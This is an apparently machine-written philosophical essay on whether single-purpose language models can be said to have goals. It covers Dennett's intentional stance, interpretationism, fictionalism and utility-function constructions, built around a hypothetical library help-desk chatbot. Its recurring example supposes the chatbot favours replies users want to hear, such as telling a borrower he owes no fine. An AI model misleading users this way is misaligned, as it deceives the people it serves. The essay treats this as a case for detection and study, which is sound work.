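# Whether Single-Purpose Language Models Can Be Said to Have Goals

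## What a single-purpose language model does and what ascribing a goal means

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and calculates which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People who use or build them often say that the model wants to predict the next word, is trying to be helpful, or only aims to please. Describing or explaining a system's behaviour by naming what it aims at is called goal ascription. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what would make a goal ascription true of a language model and whether it has to be true to be useful.

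The simplest case is a single-purpose language model, which is a trained model that does one job. It takes in text, produces text, and carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Examples include a program that sorts complaints for a water company and one that answers questions about a library. Language model agents, which run in a loop with tools so that their outputs change their later inputs, are a harder case.

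### From context to reply

The model is a neural network, a very large set of simple arithmetic units joined by connections with numerical weights. Text enters the network as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, called the context, the network computes each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, gives the example of "The cat sat on the", after which "mat", "banana" and "aardvark" each receive some probability.

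The network arrives at these probabilities by way of raw scores, one for each token. *N-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training methods, sets out the standard conversion. Software divides each score by a number called the temperature, written τ, and then applies a function that makes all the results positive and makes them add up to one:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ)

Here z(v) is the score of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 73%. At 0.5 it has 88%, and at 2 it has 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, and as the temperature rises without limit, all tokens approach equal probability.

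The software then picks one token, either by always taking the most probable one or by sampling, which means drawing one at random according to the probabilities. It adds the token to the end of the context and runs the network again on the longer text. *AdaSD* (2025) describes this loop as continuing until the model produces a special end-of-sequence token.

Nothing in this loop is specific to conversation. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan stresses this point in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), where he distinguishes the bare model, which only continues text, from the system around it. His fictional question-answering program places a hidden passage before each question. The passage introduces a dialogue between a human and a knowledgeable AI and gives a few sample questions with answers, so the most likely continuation of the whole text is an answer to the user's question.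 Real chatbots also use hidden instructions, although later training has made the sample dialogue less necessary.

### How training sets the weights

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer collects text and code, often trillions of words, shows the network the beginning of a passage and compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually follows. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the result as a base model, which is good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions.

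Fine-tuning trains the base model further on selected material. Developers usually start with example prompts and good responses, then have people rank the model's replies and train it so that the kinds of reply the raters prefer become more probable. Shanahan imagines a divisive politician called Boris Frump. Before fine-tuning, a compliment and a crude insult might be equally likely to follow the words "Boris Frump is a". After fine-tuning with raters whose instructions favour neutrality, the likely continuation is "well-known politician".

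Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the rater with an automatic test. For example, the model writes a program, software runs it against test cases, and training raises the probability of whatever earned a high reward. The two kinds of signal can also be combined. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, discusses a coding system whose reward is the number of test cases passed plus a score from a reward model, a second network that grades outputs. Many current models also learn to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, generating both token by token in the same loop.

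Shanahan holds that fine-tuning does not change the basic picture, since the result is still a model of how tokens are distributed in human language, "albeit one that has been slightly skewed". Millière and Buckner do not dispute the mechanics, but they warn against drawing too much from such descriptions. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because pretraining minimised prediction error, predicting tokens is all the model does.

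### What is fixed and what varies

After training, the developer freezes the weights, so the same context always yields the same distribution over next tokens. This is what it means for a model to have fixed input-output behaviour. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a complete reply, so the frozen network and a sampling setting such as the temperature together determine the probability of every reply to every possible conversation. They therefore define a fixed policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives a system's distribution over outputs for every possible history of inputs and outputs.

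A frozen model's replies still vary, because different questions lead to different distributions and sampling can draw different replies from the same distribution. The model can even appear to learn. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a prompt that gives the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi before it asks for Marie Curie's. Models often do better with such examples, although no weight has changed. Goldstein and Levinstein count this as real learning that lasts only until the conversation ends. In terms of the policy, the longer prompt is another history, for which the policy already had a distribution. Likewise, a user who objects to an answer and then gets a better one has changed the history but not the policy.

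Researchers can estimate a policy by running the model many times and counting how often it chooses each action. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, where GPT-OSS-20B had to choose moves on a grid. They ran it ten times on each grid and used the relative frequency of each move as its probability. Using the probability the network assigns to a move just before choosing it would have misled them, because most of the randomness comes from sampling the reasoning. Once the model has written out its reasoning, the probability of the chosen move is close to 1.

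At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so identical prompts should produce identical replies, but commercial services often return different ones. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size can change the order of additions. It is therefore a slight idealisation to say that a model on a shared server has fixed behaviour. No information passes between users this way, so the effect can be treated as a little extra noise on top of sampling.

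### The library help desk

A small example makes the competing goal ascriptions easier to compare. A library runs a help-desk chatbot on a frozen model, and the software around the model allows only four replies to each question:

- the correct answer;
- the reply the user would most like to hear;
- a referral to the library's staff;
- something off topic, such as a remark about a new thriller.

The chatbot's policy then consists of four probabilities for each question and the conversation leading up to it. Some questions have only three distinct replies, because the correct answer is also the welcome one. For example, a borrower who asks whether she can renew a book online would like to hear yes, which is correct. The two answers differ when a borrower asks whether he owes anything on a book three weeks late, because he would like to hear no but the library charges a fine.

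There are four candidates for the chatbot's goal. It might aim to produce likely text, which is what pretraining adjusted its weights to do. It might aim to answer correctly, which is what the library wants from it. It might aim to please the user, and human ratings could have pushed it that way, since people may prefer replies they like to correct ones. Or it might aim to keep the user talking, as a company's chatbot might if the company profits from long conversations.

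### Three ways to mean it

If a person had written the chatbot's replies, everyone would assume that the person wanted to be cooperative and believed the replies were cooperative. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asks whether the same is true of language models and, if so, which beliefs and desires lie behind their words. The answer depends on how much someone means by saying "the chatbot aims to please the user".

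She may mean it as a useful shorthand. Shanahan compares such talk with the remark "My watch doesn't realise we're on daylight saving time", which is harmless because nobody then asks the watch to get it right next time. People who talk like this are taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, treating a system as a rational agent to predict what it will do. A shorthand only has to save effort without misleading anyone, but Shanahan worries that language models are so fluent that people forget they are speaking in shorthand.

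She may instead mean that the sentence is literally true because of patterns in the chatbot's behaviour. This reading relies on interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* as the thesis that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. No particular neuron has to correspond to the desire, and the system need not be conscious or intelligent. On this view, the help-desk chatbot aims to please if the hypothesis that it has this aim is a good explanation of which replies it favours across the whole range of questions.

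Or she may mean that the sentence is true because of something inside the system. Representationalism supports this reading, since it requires an internal state with the right content and the right causal role. For the chatbot, that would mean at least a pattern of network activity that represents what the user would like to hear and steers the choice of reply. One chatbot might then aim to please while another with exactly the same policy does not, which would be impossible if only patterns in behaviour counted.

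The readings call for different evidence. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) divides existing research into behavioural work, which estimates goals from what a system does, and mechanistic work, which looks for them in the network's internal states. The paper finds problems with both and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Arghal and colleagues are more hopeful and combine the two kinds of evidence, but they too begin by noting that no established method exists. The sceptical *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the forms of agency that people attribute to them. Even if that is right, it counts only against the two literal readings. Someone can deny that the chatbot has any desires and still find "it aims to please" a useful guide to its replies. *The behavioral selection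 model for predicting AI motivations* deliberately uses the word "motivations" in this way throughout, to predict a model's outputs from its inputs, without claiming that the network contains anything resembling a motivation.

### What a wrong ascription costs

A policy is a complete description of a model's behaviour, but nobody can write one out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber any set of tests. A goal ascription is short, and it yields predictions for inputs that no one has tried. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) see this as the main attraction of ascribing goals and beliefs to AI systems, especially where thorough safety testing is not feasible. They also prove bounds on such predictions when behaviour is the only evidence,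 assuming that a model of the world guides the system's behaviour.

Ascribing a goal is difficult because several goals can fit the same observations. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner, and any of these preferences would get the barn painted. With animals, an observer can narrow the possibilities by starting from feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that there is no comparable list of safe guesses for language models, and that it is uncertain whether they have drives at all.

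At the help desk, the candidate goals lead to these expectations for the two borrowers:

| Candidate goal | "Can I renew this online?" | "Do I owe anything on this late book?" |
|---|---|---|
| Produce likely text | Whichever reply is commonest in similar text | Whichever reply is commonest in similar text |
| Answer correctly | Yes | Yes, there is a fine |
| Please the user | Yes | No, nothing |
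| Keep the user talking | Perhaps the remark about the thriller | Perhaps the remark about the thriller |

The "perhaps" is there because we can't predict behaviour from a goal without assuming something about what the chatbot takes to serve it, in this case about which replies keep people talking. Suppose the library tests the chatbot on a hundred questions like the one about renewals, and it answers them all correctly. The result is evidence against the goal of keeping the user talking, at least if off-topic remarks serve that goal. But it doesn't show whether the chatbot aims to answer correctly or to please the user, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't help. A librarian who concludes that the chatbot aims to answer correctly will expect it to tell the second borrower about his fine. If its policy in fact favours the reply the borrower would welcome, he will leave believing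 that he owes nothing.

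## Ascribing goals because they predict behaviour

A librarian who expects her chatbot to tell a borrower about his fine is predicting its reply from a goal she ascribes to it. Daniel Dennett built his version of interpretationism on predictions of this kind. In his view, if we can predict much of what a chatbot does by assuming that it has beliefs and desires, it wants things in the same sense that a person does.

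### Three stances

Dennett called a way of predicting a system a "stance", and Frankish applies Dennett's three stances to chatbots. An observer who takes the physical stance works out what the system's parts will do under the laws of physics. For a language model, that would mean tracing electrical signals through hardware that stores billions of weights, which is impossible in practice. The design stance is easier because the observer only assumes that the system does what its makers built it to do, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. An observer who takes the intentional stance asks what the system ought to believe and desire, given its needs and what it can perceive, and predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For example, a thirsty animal that can see a pool will probably walk towards it, unless it also believes that a predator is waiting there.

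Dennett added that we should take the intentional stance only if it gives us predictions we couldn't feasibly get otherwise, and that we shouldn't ascribe beliefs and desires more specific than those predictions require. The design stance is enough to predict what some single-purpose models will do. For example, anyone who reads a complaint about a bill can predict where the water company's program will put it, and crediting the program with a desire to sort letters doesn't improve the prediction.

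Frankish argues that the design stance is less predictive for a chatbot. It lets us predict that the reply will be appropriate, but not what the reply will be. He asks us to imagine a chatbot trained on a language we can't read. We would still expect appropriate replies, but we couldn't predict any of them. To predict what the chatbot will say, we have to treat the inputs as meaningful questions and the chatbot as having beliefs about the answers.

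Frankish illustrates this with an informal test of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT said that the novelist Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. Frankish then asked whether Balzac was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and where a reader called Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author got married. The replies were consistent, and someone who credited ChatGPT with the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv could have predicted their general content, though not their wording. The test has limits, since ChatGPT gave Paris as the place in one of the several versions Frankish ran. It is also better evidence for beliefs than for desires, because the only desire needed to predict the replies is a general desire to give suitable answers.

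### What a thermostat can want

Dennett was willing to apply the intentional stance to very simple systems. He thought it might be useful to treat a thermostat as wanting to keep something in a certain state and acting when it believes that the state is wrong. But parsimony limits the beliefs we can ascribe to it. The thermostat can't tell rooms and boilers from other things, and it would work the same way if connected to a fish tank, so it believes only that "the something is too something", as Frankish puts it.

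The computer scientist John McCarthy had already defended such ascriptions in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He ascribed to a thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (that the room should be OK). He granted that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand thermostats, but he wanted a simple case for testing definitions meant for more complicated machines. His general standard, which Lederman and Mahowald quote, is that an ascription is legitimate when it gives the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

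Dennett argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that the patterns behind useful goal ascriptions are objective and do not exist only in the observer's mind. A pattern exists in a set of data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them item by item, whether or not anyone has found that description. Two observers may notice different patterns in the same behaviour, but neither creates them. Dennett called this position mild realism. It is weaker than the view that each desire is a distinct internal state, but it still allows an ascription to be wrong.

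Goldstein and Levinstein quote a more exact version of the theory from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's book *Inquiry* (1984). On his account, someone desires an outcome if she is inclined to act in ways that would probably produce it if her beliefs were true. She believes something if she is inclined to act in ways that would probably satisfy her desires if that belief and all her others were true. Because each state is defined in terms of the other, an observer has to ascribe beliefs and desires together.

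As a result, no single reply can reveal what a chatbot wants. Suppose the help-desk chatbot tells the borrower with the late book that he owes nothing. It may know about the fine and want to please him, or it may want to answer correctly and believe that the library has no fines. To tell which, the librarian needs to ask as someone who would be glad to hear that the library has fines. She could pose as a borrower annoyed that others keep popular books too long, and ask whether the library penalises them. A chatbot that knows about the fine and wants to please will say yes, while one that wants to be correct but believes there are no fines will say no.

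### The argument from new names

Under interpretationism, whether a system has goals depends on what counts as a good explanation of its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald ask whether an explanation is accurate, whether it makes predictions in a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently, and whether those predictions are easy to derive. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to fall fails because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall. A person's desire for coffee, however, predicts that she will stop after several cups and may want more the next day.

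By these standards, they think, interpretationists already have a case for beliefs in language models. If a user writes that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for a list of Lu's features, the model may answer that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French, as we would expect if it believed the user. An explanation in terms of the network's weights would be more exact, but nobody could use it to predict the list. Even an error can fit the ascription, since a model that invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard will probably place Lu's office in Cambridge. The ascription fails only if inconsistent replies become so common that it no longer predicts much.

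Lederman and Mahowald's main argument is about intentions. It is against what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models are like libraries or photocopiers in that they pass on human knowledge and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. On a photocopied page, the word "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because an author once used it to refer to him. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even entirely new sentences from a language model can inherit their meaning from human text in a similar way. Names that the model has invented are harder to explain.

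They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts. It produced "Marion Starlight", a revolutionary who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, became paranoid and had a part in the Committee of Public Safety. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. In a stricter version of the task, which they expect models to manage, the model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. Nobody could have referred to those parts before the picture existed. The argument then runs as follows:

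1. The invented name refers to something.
2. A name refers either because whoever produced it intended it to, or because it inherits its reference from human intentions elsewhere.
3. No human text in the training data uses this name for this thing.
4. Human intentions from other sources don't explain the reference either.
5. So the model intended the name to refer.

The fourth step needs the most defence. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the people who rated the model's replies during fine-tuning can't be the source of the reference, because models without that training could probably do the task too. The model's makers are an unlikely source, because two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure the probabilities of sentences, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's words meant anything. The reference also doesn't seem to depend on the user, since a random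 text generator might produce the same prompt by chance. The reader is the remaining candidate, but if readers could make any text meaningful, then words that the wind happened to blow into the sand would be meaningful too.

Lederman and Mahowald admit that a better theory of the reader's role might avoid this problem. They also have some sympathy with people who reject the first step and say that the invented names refer to nothing. They therefore conclude only that the new names are some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions as interpretationists understand them. The names are even weaker evidence of goals. An intention to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre may last for only one conversation, and we can't infer from it whether the model also has a standing aim, such as being correct or pleasing its users.

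### Whether producing text is enough

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models meet two conditions that nearly every theory of belief and desire includes in some form, internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They think that language models meet the first, but they are less sure about the second. For an interpretationist, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. A language model only produces text, so an interpreter has few actions from which to infer either.

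One reply is that this limitation is easy to remove. Google's PaLM-E connects a language model to a robot arm, which can find a bag of crisps among other objects and pick it up. This shows that a larger system can act, but it doesn't help with a single-purpose language model such as the library's chatbot, which isn't connected to an arm.

Goldstein and Levinstein's other, more relevant reply is that much human action now consists of producing text, and that we can imagine a person who does nothing else and still has beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments in which Mei and colleagues had chatbots play economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player, the responder, rejects the proposal. A version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had earlier played the responder, while the GPT-4 version's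 offers stayed the same. Goldstein and Levinstein take such adjustments to suggest that language models can use game theory to deal with other agents. That reading seems generous. Earlier text affects everything a language model produces, so a changed offer doesn't by itself show a plan.

The general point about text still holds up well. Dennett allowed a thermostat a desire, even though it can only switch the heating on or off, which gives it fewer options than the help desk's four replies. A narrow range of outputs limits how specific a desire we can ascribe, but it doesn't rule out desires. Goldstein and Levinstein regard sensitivity to small changes in the prompt as a more serious threat, and they find the evidence on dispositions to act inconclusive.

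### Frankish's single desire

Frankish is drawn to treating chatbots as having beliefs, because doing so gives us predictions that we can't get in any other way. But beliefs alone don't move anyone to act, and he sees no grounds for crediting a chatbot with the desires that usually make people speak. People inform, warn and comfort one another because they are social animals whose needs depend on cooperation. A language model is a static system that gains nothing from informing someone.

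Frankish's solution starts from chess computers. We predict a chess computer's moves by treating it as choosing good ones, although it doesn't enjoy the game or play to pass the time. The simplest desire to ascribe to it is a desire to play chess. He proposes that chatbots likewise want to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and has to respond cooperatively by human standards, which means being suitably informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for a session, for example by asking for fiction or verse.

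Frankish attributes no basic desire to chatbots except to play the game. A chatbot may also have instrumental desires to produce particular replies, but only because those replies are good moves. On his account, ChatGPT named Berdychiv in the Balzac test because it wanted to play the game and believed that this was a suitable move. It believed this because it believed that Balzac married there. It had no desire to inform Frankish of anything. Chatbots therefore have many beliefs but, in his words, "only one goal".

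This form of interpretationism fits a single-purpose model closely, since one desire is enough to make the model an intentional system. Frankish also considers whether the one desire could be to predict the next word. He doesn't rule this out, because several interpretations may each pick out a real pattern, but he thinks it would be of little use. To predict the replies about Balzac this way, we would have to ascribe very detailed beliefs about which words follow which in each context, and we would gain nothing over the design stance.

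The single desire is less simple than it sounds, because the rules of the chat game cover so much. At the help desk, the rule about truthfulness predicts that the chatbot will tell the second borrower about his fine. If the chatbot regularly tells such borrowers that they owe nothing, Frankish could call these replies mistakes, and he says that chatbots often break this rule. But if the mistakes consistently favour what borrowers hope to hear, a desire to please predicts them and the chat game doesn't. By Frankish's own standard of predictive usefulness, ascribing the extra desire would then be justified. The chatbot's lack of needs is a reason not to expect such a desire, but it can't rule one out, since a thermostat also lacks needs and can still be ascribed a desire that predicts its behaviour.

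### Meaning without intention

Other philosophers deny that language models can have the intentions that people ascribe to them. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meanings only if they come with certain intentions, and that language models' outputs mean nothing because the models can't have those intentions. Lederman and Mahowald's argument also relies on the premise that meaning depends on intention, but runs in the opposite direction.

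They support the claim about meaning with ambiguous sentences. If someone says that there is a bat in the window, her intention determines whether she means an animal or sports equipment. This applies to any string of letters, because it could have meant something else in another language or dialect. A "boot" is footwear in Canada but may be part of a car in Britain. The intentions need not be conscious. A speaker has an implicit intention if an internal representation with the right content explains what she says.

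Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that language models lack even implicit intentions of this kind. Tokenizers split text according to how often sequences of characters occur, so tokens often don't match units of meaning. The word "bat" is encoded identically whether it means an animal or sports equipment. Every stage of training aims at predicting tokens. When a model produces directions from Jackson Heights to New York University, it calculates which tokens are likely to follow, whereas a New Yorker would consult her beliefs about the trains. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if language models have any implicit intentions, they intend only to predict the missing token.

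The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that a word starts with the same list of numbers in every context, but that each layer of the network updates the list using the surrounding words. By the time the network calculates its output, the numbers for the two kinds of bat can differ. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that any list of numbers still has countless possible interpretations. An interpretationist would say the same of brain activity, and would use behaviour to decide between the interpretations. So the disagreement is partly about whether it matters how a system computes its outputs.

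Even if a chatbot meant nothing by what it writes, that would rule out only some goals. It couldn't intend to inform a borrower about a fine, but it could still favour whichever strings of letters make borrowers reply with thanks. A thermostat doesn't mean anything when it switches on the heating, but we can still say that it aims at a certain temperature.

### Goals as a useful fiction

Milder sceptics still talk about what a model wants, but deny that this talk is literally true. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also holds that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless. But he thinks users aren't confused, because they are playing a game of make-believe in which the text comes from a fictional speaker.

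Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a simple early computer program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and he thought she was deluded. Mallory finds this implausible. If she had thought the program was a person, she might have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was more like someone who cries at a play and doesn't want a colleague to see.

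Make-believe can also tell us about the real world. Someone who learns that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot finds out where the town is by pretending that Italy is a boot. Similarly, people "ask" a pocket calculator for a sum and it "answers". They can rely on the result because the marks on the screen match what correct arithmetic would give. Mallory writes about meaning and speakers, but his account extends easily to goals. On that account, a librarian who says that the chatbot wants to please would be predicting how it will reply by pretending that it has a desire.

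On this account she keeps all her predictions, but it is less clear what she gains by calling the chatbot's goals fiction. Pretending that the chatbot wants to please borrowers may predict its behaviour better than pretending that it wants to drive them away, and something about the chatbot must explain the difference. For Dennett, that pattern is enough to make the ascription true. He also saw no principled line between systems that have desires and systems that are merely convenient to treat as having them. Mallory could reply that comparing Italy to a boot can work well without making Italy a boot. They disagree about whether successful prediction makes an ascription true or only useful.

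### Goals that come from training

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, are more confident than anyone else in this debate. They start from users' observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, and infer that it has the beliefs, desires and intentions that answering involves, including a desire to answer its users' questions. They are surer of the observation than of any philosophical theory that might be used against it.

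Cappelen and Dever answer several objections to model goals while arguing that things can go better or worse for a chatbot. Some critics say that a chatbot has no goals because it was merely trained to behave in certain ways. Cappelen and Dever call this the "just an X" fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill consists of dyed linen and cotton, and it is still worth a hundred dollars. Likewise, a desire caused by training may still be a desire. Another objection is that the goals belong to the trainers because the chatbot didn't choose them. Cappelen and Dever reply that children get many of their interests from their parents, and the interests are still the children's own. They add that ChatGPT can pick a goal when a user asks it to, for example whether to win or lose from a given chess position. They also think it doesn't matter that a chatbot feels no distress when it fails. A person's projects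 can fail after her death, and her life may still have gone less well as a result, even though she can't feel anything about it.

Cappelen and Dever also explain how training could produce an aim. A heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did so, and an orange juicer has its function because a designer intended it. ChatGPT fits neither case well, but during training the weights that score well persist and the others change. They think this history is close enough to natural selection to give the network aims.

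These replies remove some bad reasons for denying that chatbots have goals, but they help less in finding out which goals a particular chatbot has. When Cappelen and Dever asked the chatbot Claude what else it wanted, its list included understanding its users, correcting its mistakes and staying consistent. But training on human text and human ratings could produce such a list even if the items on it predict nothing else the chatbot does. The library's chatbot, for example, might say that it aims to be accurate and still tell borrowers that they owe nothing.

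### Evidence of agency or its definition

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) gives the most developed recent answer to the charge that ascribing goals is only a convenient way of speaking. List thinks Dennett goes too far in defining an agent as anything we can predict well from the intentional stance. He instead treats the success of such predictions as evidence of agency. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move, but gravity doesn't consist in the success of their explanations. In the same way, if we can explain a system well only by ascribing goals to it, we have good reason to think it has them.

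List therefore rejects the suggestion that we can accept such talk as useful and stop there. He also denies that describing the algorithm makes it false to describe the system in terms of goals. A computer consists of circuits, yet software engineers couldn't do their work without talking about applications. Critics often point out that language models give inconsistent answers and learn only to fit statistical patterns. List replies that such training may still produce states that work like beliefs, because these states help with prediction, and that research will have to settle whether it does.

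List's account of free will adds a test that is also useful for ascribing goals. A mental state controls an action if the agent wouldn't have acted that way without that state, and would have done the same in similar circumstances with it. If a desire to please explains why the chatbot told a borrower with a fine that he owed nothing, then without that desire it would have mentioned the fine, and with that desire it would mislead other borrowers in the same position. List finds good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, but he doesn't try to settle whether any current system has free will.

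The dispute is still open. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like. That is hard to reconcile with Dennett's own statement, which Frankish quotes, that a system we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA but survives with modern chatbots. The review makes a stronger point when it replies that a more convincing conversation might only strengthen the illusion.

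Interpretationists can accept this. Lederman and Mahowald say that people may be wrong about whether an explanation is good, as someone whom ELIZA fooled for an hour would be. So the fact that it feels natural to say a chatbot wants something is poor evidence that it does. The test is how well the ascription predicts replies that nobody has seen yet.

### What the goal adds to a list of replies

Suppose the library has a log of 1,000 different questions and the chatbot's reply to each. The log says nothing about the next new question. "It wants to answer correctly" does, provided that the librarian also assumes that the chatbot has accurate beliefs about the library's rules. She can then predict what will happen in cases like these:

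- A borrower asks about a film that was due back on a public holiday, which nobody has asked before. The chatbot will give whatever answer the rules imply.
- The library abolishes fines for children and adds the new rule to the chatbot's hidden instructions. A child who asks an old question will now get a different reply.
- A borrower with a late book asks whether to bring any money. The chatbot will say yes, although the question doesn't mention fines.
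- Someone asks about a matter that the chatbot has no information on. It will probably refer the question to the staff.

Ascribing the goal also lets the librarian record the log in fewer bits, which is what Dennett required of a real pattern. Suppose that each question has four possible replies. Recording each reply takes two bits, so the whole log of 1,000 replies takes 2,000 bits. If the chatbot answered correctly 950 times, the librarian can instead write down the goal and list the 50 exceptions. Each exception takes about 10 bits to identify the question and fewer than 2 to identify the reply, for a total of about 580 bits. She also has to include the library's rules, but these don't get longer as the log grows. With about 170 exceptions, this method would no longer save any bits.

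But the library built the chatbot to give correct answers, so the design stance yields most of the same predictions as the intentional stance. Saying that the chatbot wants to answer correctly adds little to saying that it works. The intentional stance is more useful when the chatbot fails. From the design stance, the librarian can conclude only that something went wrong in the 50 exceptions. If the chatbot had picked at random among the three incorrect replies each time, about 17 of the 50 errors would have been the reply that the borrower hoped for. If she finds 40, she has evidence that the chatbot also favours replies that please people, and she knows which answers to check first.

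## Why every input-output system maximises some utility function

Economists and AI researchers usually express a goal as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. A system maximises expected utility if it always takes the action with the highest average utility, where each possible result is weighted by its probability. Anyone can write down a utility function that a given chatbot maximises, and can do the same for anything else that turns inputs into outputs. Learning that a chatbot maximises some utility function therefore doesn't distinguish it from other such systems.

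### One point for each expected reply

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explains how. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, starts with a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action after the same history. For every history h and action a, he defines:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy earns one point at every step, and no action can earn more, so the policy maximises U. The proof uses no facts about the system, so it applies to a chess program, a thermostat or a rock.

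The construction needs a correction if conversations can end. A commenter on Shah's essay, who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction, pointed out that a maximiser might depart from the policy to earn more later. Suppose a borrower asks the help-desk chatbot about opening hours, gets the right answer, says thanks, gets one more reply and leaves. The policy has earned 2 points. A rival chatbot opens with the remark about the thriller, which earns nothing. But if the borrower then sends five more messages, and the rival answers each as the policy would have at that stage, it earns 5 points and beats the policy. To prevent this, the utility function must award no points from the first departure onward. A system that departs at its kth reply then earns k − 1 points, while the policy would have earned at least k. Shah replied that he had assumed the interaction never ends,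 in which case he thought either version would work.

### Chatbots that sample

Most chatbots sample their replies, so they can reply to the same history in different ways. Suppose that when a borrower asks about his late book, the chatbot gives the correct answer 60% of the time, the welcome answer 30%, a referral to the staff 8% and the remark about the thriller 2%. If all four replies have a utility of 1, this policy has an expected utility of 1, but so does giving each reply a quarter of the time, or always mentioning the thriller. A maximiser would be indifferent among these policies, so U doesn't determine the probabilities.

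Whatever utilities we assign, a system that samples among several replies maximises expected utility only if those replies tie for the highest utility. Expected utility is a weighted average of the replies' utilities, so any chance of giving a lower-scoring reply brings it below the maximum. If the correct answer scores even slightly more than the rest, a maximiser must give it every time. If several replies tie for the highest score, any other way of choosing among them would do equally well.

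We can repair the construction by counting the software's random numbers as part of the input, which makes the policy deterministic again. Or we can give the chatbot 1 for drawing from the 60/30/8/2 distribution and 0 for drawing from any other. Both repairs work only because we copy the missing information from the policy into the utility function.

### What the function predicts

Now suppose that the library sets the temperature to zero, and that the chatbot answers the question about renewals correctly but tells the borrower with the late book that he owes nothing. Its utility function for these two questions is as follows:

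| Reply | "Can I renew this online?" | "Do I owe anything on this late book?" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 0 |
| Welcome answer | 1 (the same reply) | 1 |
| Referral to staff | 0 | 0 |
| Remark about the thriller | 0 | 0 |

The table records what the chatbot replies. To add a column for the question about the film that was due back on a public holiday, the librarian has to find out how the chatbot answers it, and by then she no longer needs a prediction. The utility function also saves no space, because recording which reply gets the 1 takes as many bits as recording the reply itself.

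Any possible log would be consistent with the claim that the chatbot maximises a function of this kind. There are about 10⁶⁰² ways to answer 1,000 questions with four possible replies each, and every one of these ways maximises its own version of U.

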